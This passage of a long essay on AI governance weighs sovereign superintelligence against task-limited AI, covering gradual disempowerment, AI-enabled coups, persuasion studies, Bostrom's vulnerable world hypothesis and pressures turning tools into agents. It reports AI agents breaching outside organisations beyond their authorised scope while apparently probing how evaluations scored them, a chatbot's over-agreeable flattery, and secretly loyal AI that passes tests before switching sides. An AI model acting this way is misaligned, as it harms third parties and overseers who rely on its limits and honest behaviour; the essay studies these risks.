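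However, the sovereign would protect only the ways of life that its goal allowed, and a community it left out would have nowhere to appeal. The sovereign could also make the same mistake everywhere at once. Rost draws on research into "polycentric" government, in which many separate authorities try different things and most survive when one fails. Rost suggests that several superintelligent systems with different goals might check one another. They could catch some of each other's mistakes, but if the systems agreed on something that people opposed, people still could not overrule them.

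## Whether people stay in charge when AI stays task-limited

If a task-limited AI works as intended, the people it obeys can overrule it, but no one else can. Everyone else depends on those people to keep resisting the temptation to misuse it, which Arbital's entry on task-directed AGI calls an "ongoing moral hazard". A leader may resist for years and then give in, and the next leader may not resist at all.

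In the comments under the same entry, Yudkowsky says he would want people to direct even a machine that could answer every well-defined question better than they could. He thinks human values point in a better direction than anything the machine would come up with alone. One of his examples is people's reluctance to give everything away to a blackmailer. The case for a genie therefore assumes that its users' values stay sound while they use it.

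Wei Dai doubts that people would stay in charge of task-limited AI, even if they meant well and the AI always followed their orders. AI could give people power so quickly that their moral development fell behind, or offer them pleasures far harder to resist than today's video games. If they asked it what they most wanted, it might find things that appealed to them only because of some flaw in their judgement. If they asked for moral advice, it might produce arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

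Users could reduce these dangers by giving very few orders. A careful team might ask only for a way to shut down unsafe AI projects with as little disruption as possible, and then switch the genie off. But being able to shut down other people's projects for decades is a great power, and the world would have to trust whoever held it.

### One machine, three kinds of owner

Suppose a genie can do the work of a million skilled people, from engineers and lawyers to drone pilots, and always obeys its owner.

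If one government owns the genie, a president who wants to cancel an election no longer needs much help. Today the order would pass through thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers, who could block it if enough of them refused. The genie would carry it out without them. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, thinks that whoever controls the first superintelligence might become something like a world government without anyone planning it. The project that builds the superintelligence has to decide whose orders it will follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If superintelligent labour soon made up more than 99 per cent of the economy, that board would decide what happened next. The result would be a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, and that agency would be a group of people giving orders to a genie.

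If ten firms each own a copy of a task-limited AI, customers can leave a firm that treats them badly, and nine of the firms have good reason to stop the tenth from taking over. But because the firms compete, one whose managers insist on approving every important decision may lose business to one whose managers leave those decisions to the AI. The firms might also merge or make a private deal.

If everyone has a copy of a task-limited AI, nobody can rule just by owning one. People would still have unequal power, because someone with a thousand times as much computing power could run a thousand times as many copies. Some owners would also try to use theirs for mass murder.

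If each owner had, say, a 5 per cent chance of attempting something terrible, ten independent owners would create about a 40 per cent chance of at least one attempt. With eight billion owners, an attempt would be almost certain. Spreading genies among more owners is therefore safer only if the other owners can stop such attempts. They are better placed to prevent tyranny than catastrophe. Nine firms could probably prevent a tenth from seizing parliament, but they might not be able to contain a new virus.

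### Losing influence without a rebellion

Competition among the ten firms might leave most people powerless even if no firm wanted that. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that markets, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and cooperation to function. AI could remove that need.

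Wages account for about 60 per cent of American output and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people earn that money by working. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, wages shrink and firms have less reason to make what people want. Firms and workers would also have less reason to invest in skills that machines might soon replace, which would speed up the change. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the world is very rich.

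States have educated their citizens and given them political rights partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to staff its police and army would depend on its citizens even less. Elections might continue, but ministers would rely on AI to draft and explain the laws. Police who could predict unrest could stop a protest before it began.

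Ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. Machines that write, select and pass on ideas could keep harmful ones going without human help. Kulveit and colleagues compare the possible future of human culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Indigenous artists there have better tools and larger audiences than ever, but their cultures remain marginal within modern states. A world without an autonomous superintelligence might likewise contain thousands of ways of life that have almost no influence on the wider world.

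These changes also reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and the resulting laws and attitudes bring them more profit.

Limiting AI to set tasks doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues write that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system successfully does what its instructions specify. For example, a firm might use AI to cut costs, a ministry might use it to speed up decisions, and a lonely person might prefer an AI companion with endless patience.

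Limiting AI to set tasks does make the most extreme version less likely, though. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy devoted mainly to AI operations, including vast calculations that serve no human purpose. A machine that stops when its job is finished has no further projects to spend money on, and somebody has to order the next job. More likely, a few owners keep their influence and most other people lose theirs. The extreme version becomes possible again if institutions renew the machines' orders automatically, as the ministry in the coal example might, until nobody is really deciding anything.

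### Would people notice and stop it?

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would see this happening and act together to prevent it. They reply that anyone who resists is at a disadvantage. A firm that keeps its human managers may lose customers, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. This is a good reply because noticing the problem is easier than acting together to prevent it. Most Americans already tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down, but that has not given them a way to make every company and country slow it down.

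Another objection is that institutions keep one another in check. If automation destroys wages, for instance, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this moves the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes, and if it cut the payments, they could not strike, because they would have no jobs.

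One oil state, Norway, is a counterexample. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive when a state gains a large income from something other than its people's work. But Norway, like every other country so far, still needs people to run its hospitals, courts and army, so its history doesn't show what would happen to democracy in a state that needs almost no one's work.

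People might instead protect themselves by owning shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge (2025) that ownership doesn't preserve power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. This is fair evidence that owners can lose influence, but not that they would go hungry.

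*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Mass unemployment might bring down governments, or dry up investment in AI, before machines had replaced everyone whose cooperation mattered. People would then have another chance to set the rules, but the same crisis could give a small group its best chance to seize power.

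### Taking power with loyal machines

A coup usually needs many willing people, including soldiers to take the streets, officials to accept new orders, and engineers to keep the power on. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), which MacAskill summarises in his essay for Forethought, describes how AI could make most of these people unnecessary.

A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to his office or the law. An executive at an AI company could secretly train a system to be loyal to him, and several armies might later buy it. The system could pass its tests and work well for years until he told it to change sides. A small group with sole use of a system far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design could also strike before others caught up.

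In all these cases the AI does what somebody wants. Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the danger that it will act outside its orders, but it also makes controlling the AI more valuable.

MacAskill lists several safeguards. Developers could train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, test it thoroughly, and restrict even senior executives' access to it. Armies could buy from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government could oversee how they use AI. Companies could publish enough about their systems for outsiders to notice a growing danger.

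An AI that refuses unlawful orders can still be task-limited, because it starts nothing on its own. But somebody has to decide which orders are unlawful, and in a constitutional crisis both sides usually claim to be acting lawfully. A president who orders the arrest of a general might be stopping a coup or carrying one out. Developers could make military systems wait until a court and the legislature had both confirmed such an order. That would probably be safer than leaving the decision to one person or to the machine, though the delay might be disastrous during an invasion.

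All these safeguards have to be in place before the machines replace the soldiers and officials who could have refused orders. After that, the people who already control the machines would have to agree to any new limits.

### What users already hand over

Individuals can also give up control one conversation at a time. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and two of their co-authors had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

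They looked for conversations that might leave users with false beliefs, lead them to adopt moral judgements that weren't really their own, or get them to act against their values. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". In a check against human raters, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of theirs.

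About 1 conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and severe risks of distorting moral judgements or actions were rarer still. Distorted beliefs most often came from Claude agreeing too readily with what users already thought. Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

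Actual harm is harder to detect, because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. In 0.018 per cent, they found signs that users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written and later regretting it. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 48,000 and 18,000 cases.

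Users who rated a conversation gave it a thumbs-up more often if it carried at least a moderate risk. The share of rated conversations with such a risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the cause was the AI, its users or a change in who left ratings.

This is good evidence that an AI can take over part of a person's judgement just by answering questions, and that some people want it to. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI leaves people worse off overall, because the study didn't compare these users with people who took their problems to a friend or an astrologer. The study also counts every conversation equally, so a legislator who lets AI decide how to vote would count no more than a teenager who lets it write a text message, though the legislator's choice could affect a whole country. Sharma and colleagues suggest, but didn't test,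 that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while expressing human values less faithfully. That would connect their findings to gradual disempowerment.

### Persuasion on request

An AI that changes people's minds for a client is also doing a set task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current systems do this. The researchers, most of them from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

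AI shifted people's opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave some of them about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters were still less persuasive than the AI, and matched it only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human.

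The advantage seems to come from how much information AI can provide. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people were very poor at telling them apart.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, both relative to a conversation about something else.

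When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

These figures don't translate directly into votes. The participants were paid volunteers who talked with a stranger for about 14 minutes and heard nobody argue the other side. In an election, both parties could use AI, and voters would also hear from their friends. But people may talk to the same assistant every day for years, and a single conversation can't show how that would affect their opinions.

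Hackenburg and colleagues see two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich campaigns might get better systems than poor ones. Even if everyone had the same systems, the companies supplying them could decide which positions the systems would argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with large ones, so wide access might spread influence more evenly. But wide access wouldn't reduce the suppliers' power, which would be greatest if most people relied on two or three companies.

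### The case for ordinary institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic measures. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society over decades and gave institutions time to adapt. They expect people and organisations to stay in charge of AI far more advanced than today's, and they expect controlling it to become a growing share of human work.

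"AI as Normal Technology" points out that new methods spread slowly where mistakes are costly. In tests by the health-records company Epic, its own tool seemed good at predicting sepsis, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. This was partly because it relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which wouldn't help anyone catch the illness early. Regulation adds further delay and can respond to new dangers. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new rules, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

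Many people can also adopt AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures are now two years old, so they are better evidence that adoption is generally slow than of how much people use AI today.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a gradual process. Their main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is about whether institutions will always need people for something. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that machines can't yet do, as they have before, which would leave workers with some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could take over the new tasks too. If controlling AI becomes the main human job, the answer will depend on whether people can do that job better than another AI.

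Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea, and they don't try to predict what will follow the world they describe. Their argument gives some reason to expect people to stay in charge of a Tool AI world for decades, but little reassurance about superintelligent genies or about an outcome meant to be final. Even if "people and organizations" keep control, most people could have very little of it.

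### Spreading the power deliberately

Aguirre, who wants AI to remain a tool, doesn't expect power to spread by itself. In his chapter in Keep The Future Human, he says the first step is to prevent AGI and superintelligence, because a company or government that controlled machines able to replace whole groups of people would gain those groups' power.

He doesn't think releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify would solve the rest of the problem. Users could remove the safety measures, and openness may not break up the industry. Free operating systems have existed for decades, but Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market.

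One of his remedies is an AI assistant with a fiduciary duty to its user, which must put the user's interests ahead of its provider's, as a lawyer must put a client's interests first. Public bodies, charities and certified companies would offer these assistants to everyone. A tenant in a dispute with a large landlord could have expert help as good as the landlord's, and a voter could have an assistant check a campaign's claims. Such assistants would be a good defence against the kind of persuasion that Hackenburg and colleagues studied.

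The duty would be harder to apply to the users in Sharma and colleagues' study, many of whom asked for flattery or for someone to decide for them. An assistant that always did what they asked might weaken their judgement, and one that overrode them for their own good would be a small version of the benevolent ruler that Sparrow objects to. The best compromise may be for people to set rules for their own assistant in advance, such as that it should never tell them whether to end a relationship.

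Aguirre also proposes public ownership. Governments or non-profit organisations could develop AI under democratic oversight. Governments could also tax AI companies, put part of the money into a fund that owns shares in them, and pay everyone a dividend. Under a scheme called "data dignity", companies would pay the people whose writing and other work trained their systems.

These payments would prevent a lot of poverty, but they wouldn't necessarily give people power. A government that controls the fund can threaten to withhold the dividend, so people would again depend on the state. Citizens would be safer if they owned the shares themselves and could vote on how the companies behaved. Even then, they would need courts and police to enforce their rights, and a ruler with a loyal robot police force could ignore the shares and the courts. Public ownership therefore works only if the safeguards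 against coups also hold. Data payments would give people bargaining power only while companies needed new human data.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could argue for people's interests fast enough to keep up with an automated economy. They also want governments to track how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision, so that people can see their influence shrinking. They regard legal limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps, because companies and countries will try harder to get around the rules as the forbidden uses become more valuable.

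### Sufficient, necessary or neither

Limiting AI to assigned tasks isn't enough to preserve human agency. A president whose AI obeys every order can dominate everyone else, and competing firms can push most people aside even if their AIs never disobey. Task-limited AI doesn't guarantee pluralism either. One owner could use it to impose a single way of life as thoroughly as an autonomous superintelligence could, and competition could make societies more alike even if nobody wanted that.

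Doing without a sovereign is necessary for collective self-government, but not for a large degree of personal freedom. People can't have the final say over their common future under a sovereign that nobody can remove. They don't need powerful AI tools to have that say, since people in a frozen world could govern themselves too. If they mainly want to run their own lives and communities, a sovereign that enforced only a few rules might leave them freer than a dictator with a genie would.

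People would stay in charge of a task-limited world through their practical ability to stop a government or company they oppose. People have that ability now partly because rulers need soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If machines take over those jobs, the law would have to require human consent for the most important decisions, such as using force against citizens or changing whom the machines obey. Such rules would make a country slower to act and perhaps poorer, and it would have to keep them even when its rivals had no such rules.

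## Whether a world without a sovereign can stay safe

A society that required human consent for its gravest decisions would have to keep requiring it for as long as the machines existed. A permanent ban on sovereigns would have to last just as long, through every other dangerous invention people make in the meantime.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known reason to doubt that such a world could last. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and a technology cannot be uninvented.

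### Why one authority looks like the cure

In Bostrom's terms, nuclear weapons are a grey ball, harmful but not destructive of civilization by default, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a bomb could instead be made from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government that learned of this could close its physics departments, but some of the students it sent home would work out why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide them. Even in his optimistic scenario, people abandon the cities and the authorities execute anyone they catch with the materials.

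Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

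By devastation, Bostrom means harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That is well short of an existential catastrophe, so a world could be vulnerable in his sense and still recover. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

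A black ball could do its damage in several ways:

- **Easy destruction:** individuals or small groups can kill on a vast scale, as with the glass-and-battery bomb.
- **Rewards for attacking:** powerful states gain by striking first. The Cold War might have gone this way if missile submarines had been easy to track.
- **Many small harms:** millions of people each gain from doing slight damage, as in a much worse version of global warming.
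- **Hidden danger:** careful people use a technology that seems safe, and they are wrong.

Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as an example of the second kind, because a leading developer might launch an unsafe system rather than lose its lead. A world that renounces sovereigns must therefore deal with at least this vulnerability, regardless of what other technologies are possible.

Bostrom thinks milder remedies would be inadequate. He argues that stopping all invention would be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would stagnate permanently, and that changing people's motives would help little if destruction were easy. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of users a new weapon would need to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to hundreds. He therefore turns to policing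 that intercepts almost every attempt, together with global governance strong enough to bind every state.

A singleton, in which one agency stands above all states, could forbid every state to build a weapon and make sure that every state polices its own citizens. Bostrom allows that the necessary power might belong to multilateral institutions or to one dominant country. Bostrom and colleagues suggest favouring paths of AI development that give some actor a large enough advantage to stabilise the world in an emergency.

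Either a sovereign superintelligence or a human government could fill this role. In Bostrom's sketch of extreme policing, everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and flags anything suspicious, and a human officer decides whether to call, send a drone or make an arrest. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1 per cent of world output. The software is task-limited AI. The hypothesis is therefore a reason to want very strong government, but it would take a separate argument to show that a machine should govern.

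### Low danger and falling danger

Whether any of this is needed depends on how background risk changes over time. If h(t) is the yearly risk of existential catastrophe t years from now, the chance of surviving until year T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt)

The integral adds up the risk from every year. If that total grows without limit, catastrophe is eventually certain, and if it approaches a finite number, humanity has some chance of never suffering one. Nobody knows the true rates, so the ones in this table are illustrative.

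| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | 0% |
| Constant 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| Starts at 0.1%, halves every 1,000 years | 91% | 49% | 24% | 24% |
| Starts at 0.1%, halves every 100 years | 93% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year halves the chance of survival about every 693 years. Cutting the risk to a tenth only lengthens that to about 6,930 years. But if the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and falls smoothly, halving each century, the yearly risks add up to about 0.144, which leaves an 87 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If the risk instead stayed level during each century and halved at the end of it, the chance would be about 82 per cent.

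The danger also has to fall fast enough. Suppose it fell to half of its starting level after one century, a third after two and a quarter after three. The sum of the yearly risks would still grow without limit, so the chance of survival would keep falling, to about 63 per cent after 10,000 years and 20 per cent after a billion. Survival would be even less likely in the long run if the danger stopped falling at some minimum. If it halved each century but never went below one in 100,000 a year, the chance of survival would eventually halve about every 69,000 years.

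Renunciation is meant to be permanent, so it requires danger to keep falling towards zero, not just stay low. Open-ended deferral requires less, because a later generation could still launch a sovereign if progress on safety stopped.

Suppose that a successful sovereign would end all background risk, which is the most its defenders could hope for. If the background risk is constant, launching gives a better chance of lasting survival than never launching, unless the launch is certain to fail, as Binder's model also implies. If the risk instead starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves each century, launching gives the better chance only if the launch risk is below about 13 per cent. After one safe century, the remaining background risk would total about 7 per cent, so people should accept a launch only if its risk is below that. After two, the limit would be about 3.5 per cent. If the world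 keeps getting safer, the case for a launch weakens unless launches get safer at the same pace.

People may also badly misjudge a one-off risk. Before the American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo in 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in an earlier one, which correctly found that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Estimates of background risk are no more reliable, but people who live with a yearly danger can correct their estimates as they go, whereas a failed launch may leave nobody alive to do so.

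In his 2026 paper, Bostrom writes that the existential risk humanity faces without superintelligence looks set to increase as other powerful technologies emerge. He adds that systems just short of AGI could spread the means to make new bioweapons or to control huge swarms of drones. Humanity could survive such a rise in risk if it were short. A century of existential risk at 0.3 per cent a year would cut the chance of lasting survival by about a quarter, however safe the later centuries were.

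### Whether limited AI can make the danger fall

Drexler is hopeful that a world without a sovereign can stay safe, partly because he thinks AI will change what states have to fight over. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he argues that if AI could multiply the world's resources a thousandfold, getting a bigger share would matter much less to anyone than making sure the growth happens. How much less depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to people as they get richer.

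Suppose two blocs each own half of everything and expect to share the growth equally. One of them could try to seize 90 per cent of it, at the risk of ending up with only what it has today. If value rises in proportion to wealth, the attempt is worthwhile up to a 44 per cent risk of failure. If, as Drexler assumes, each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of value, the limit is about 8 per cent.

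Drexler accepts that wealth doesn't make anyone secure, since a rich neighbour can still attack. He proposes combining inspection with defence. An AI inspector in a rival's laboratory might answer only the questions that both sides had agreed on, such as whether the freezers hold a listed pathogen. Software would redact everything else and limit how many questions anyone could ask, and several parties would have to approve each search. States could also use their new productive capacity to build defensive systems so quickly and on such a scale that attacking became pointless, and their rivals could verify that the systems were purely defensive.

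Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, made a related case in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* for speeding up technologies that favour defenders, such as air filtering that stops infections from spreading indoors. He prefers defences that need no central authority, because a filter protects everyone in the room without anyone having to decide who is dangerous. If enough protection of this kind were possible, the world could become safer without a singleton.

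Bostrom thinks there may be no protective technology against nuclear weapons, and that in some fields attackers could keep the advantage even after technology has advanced as far as it can. Defence also has to succeed far more often than attack does. A system that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts has a 63 per cent chance of letting at least one through in 1,000 attempts. A single nuclear bomb that gets through destroys a city, and a pathogen that spreads by itself could kill billions.

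The speed at which a threat could appear makes this worse. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill. Bostrom thinks the warning could be as short as hours or days, which is too short to set up new defences. He therefore recommends holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. Task-limited AI is well suited to this because people choose its tasks. They could order ten years of work on vaccines and disease monitoring before anyone asked for a more powerful way to edit viruses. But one government's restraint achieves little if another orders its AI to develop the dangerous technologies first.

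A sovereign would face the same physical limits. If no filter or vaccine could stop some pathogen, even a superintelligence would have to prevent people from making it, which means watching them. A sovereign's advantage over well-equipped human governments is therefore mostly in policing and coordination.

The case for defence looks good in computer security, where a proof can rule out whole classes of attack, and fair against disease. It looks poor against nuclear weapons, where agreements have done more than missile defences. The total risk can't fall below the risk from any one undefended field, so better software would still leave the risk of nuclear war that the arsenals create.

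The balance also differs between the two kinds of task-limited world. In the set-task world, superintelligent genies could build much better defences, but they would also make discoveries much faster, including dangerous ones. Bostrom and colleagues warn that superintelligence might discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once invented. In the Tool AI world, there would be fewer such discoveries but weaker tools to contain them.

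### From tools to agents

All this assumes that AI stays within its tasks. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a 2016 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives two reasons to expect that people will turn tools into agents.

The first pressure to remove human checks is speed. If human checking takes half the time of each decision a trading system makes, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. The better the software becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Human checking may also become useless before anyone removes it. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked among its suggestions. By around 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

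Gwern's other reason is that agents should be better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to spend on a problem will learn more from the same effort. For instance, a medical trial that may stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would. The essay offers a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It also leaves out safety, and a machine's owners may be wise to withhold an option even if it improves the machine's performance.

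*Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, describes how a tool AI's own advice could start turning it into an agent. Someone asks the AI for the best plan that uses the resources they have. The AI is one of those resources, and probably the most capable, so the best plan may well be to let it act. This could happen even if the AI had no desires. To keep it a tool, people would have to reject the most effective plan every time that plan involved letting the AI act.

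Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from their book's online supplement, that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that developers are deliberately making them more agentic because customers want it.

Developers' reports from 2026 fit these predictions. Anthropic wrote in September that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, although people still supervise the work. In its June essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that Claude had written over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

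The companies made these measurements themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26 per cent. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities. But within a few months developers had handed over much of the work that decides what the next systems will be like, and people in a task-limited world would most want to control that kind of work.

Some agents have also gone beyond what their operators allowed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. In July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests. In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal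 report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

None of these systems was a sovereign. They were given specific tasks and overreached, like the broomstick that floods the workshop in Arbital's example. The cases are good evidence that developers can't yet make a capable agent keep to its limits, and weaker evidence that it can't be done. OpenAI's decision also shows that a company will sometimes hold back a product for this reason while competing with other developers, though a permanent ban would need every developer to do the same indefinitely.

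Gwern's argument is a stronger objection to oracles and Aguirre's tools than to the set-task world, which already allows a genie to work alone for a year. That genie stays task-limited as long as its mandate ends, but a firm whose AI has to stop each December for new orders may lose business to one whose AI carries on. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of disaster "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but says the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

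### Enforcing a ban for ever

Somebody would therefore have to resist that pressure permanently. An agency able to stop every sovereign would need to find secret projects in any country and shut them down, even against the will of powerful governments. Bostrom grants that this much power could do serious harm. A despot could use its surveillance to prevent rebellion, and a majority could use it to crush unpopular ways of life. If believers in a harmful ideology took over a world government, political progress might end, because the regime would never let anyone show that an alternative worked better.

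Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off until an emergency. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later ruler would only have to switch it fully on. Safeguards might help, such as requiring several independent bodies to approve its use and showing each official only the information they need. Bostrom also suggests that a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a crueller one from being built in a panic. He does not say whether the protection is worth the danger, and he says he has set aside most of the arguments against such a system.

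The precedent for relying on a weaker agency is poor. During the Cold War, both sides accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have reduced the risk by scrapping most of their weapons. Instead, they and other countries spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. Bostrom's 2026 paper lists ways an agreement to pause AI could fail similarly. Signatories might cheat in secret, work might move to less scrupulous countries, or an exemption for national security might push the most dangerous projects into the military.

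An agency that prevents launches could fail by missing one that ends in disaster or by becoming a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Both risks belong in the same calculation, because such a tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. A 0.1 per cent yearly chance of either failure alone would halve the chance of a good outcome every 693 years. Defenders of renunciation need an agency that becomes both more reliable and more accountable over time, and no institution has yet managed that for even a few centuries.

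The dilemma is less severe while a sovereign needs a large data centre. Inspectors can then watch buildings and chips instead of people, and only a few governments and companies need watching. But the amount of hardware needed may shrink. Suppose a sovereign would need 100,000 chips today, and better algorithms halve that number every two years. After 20 years it would need about 100 chips, and after 33 years it would need one. The police would then have to watch everybody, as with the glass-and-battery bomb. Bostrom mentions this as an extreme case, in which a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it.

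Yudkowsky and Soares propose banning research into better algorithms, which would slow this down. But the authorities would then have to police ideas, which is harder than counting chips and more dangerous to a free society.

If someone secretly built a sovereign in the set-task world, the authorities might still contain it, because they would already have superintelligent genies running on far more hardware. The Tool AI world has tighter limits on AI, but it would depend more heavily on perfect enforcement. Its inspectors would be using tools deliberately weaker than whatever a cheat might build, so they would have to find every project before it finished.

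### Other technologies that people have banned

Aguirre points out that humanity has limited dangerous technologies before, including nuclear weapons, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. His proposed caps on computing power would work a little like controls on nuclear material. Governments could check compliance through the few companies that make AI chips, and the chips could contain security features like those in modern phones.

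The nuclear precedent is encouraging in some ways. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, no terrorist group is known to have had one, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 international agreement, successfully curbed the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

However, the world could survive the failures of nuclear control. Nine states acquired the bomb, and people still reasonably count the effort as a partial success. A ban on sovereigns might not survive even one failure, because a sovereign might prevent anyone from restoring it. Cheating is also a real possibility. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1970s and ran a large secret weapons programme for years afterwards, though the convention recovered.

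AI also differs from nuclear weapons in its physical bottleneck. A nuclear bomb needs a certain amount of fissile material, which no software can replace. There is no known minimum for the computation a given level of AI needs, and anyone who obtains a finished system can copy it. New methods could make uranium easier to enrich too, which is why Bostrom says people shouldn't work on laser enrichment. But a state would still have to obtain the uranium, whereas a stolen AI model fits on ordinary storage devices.

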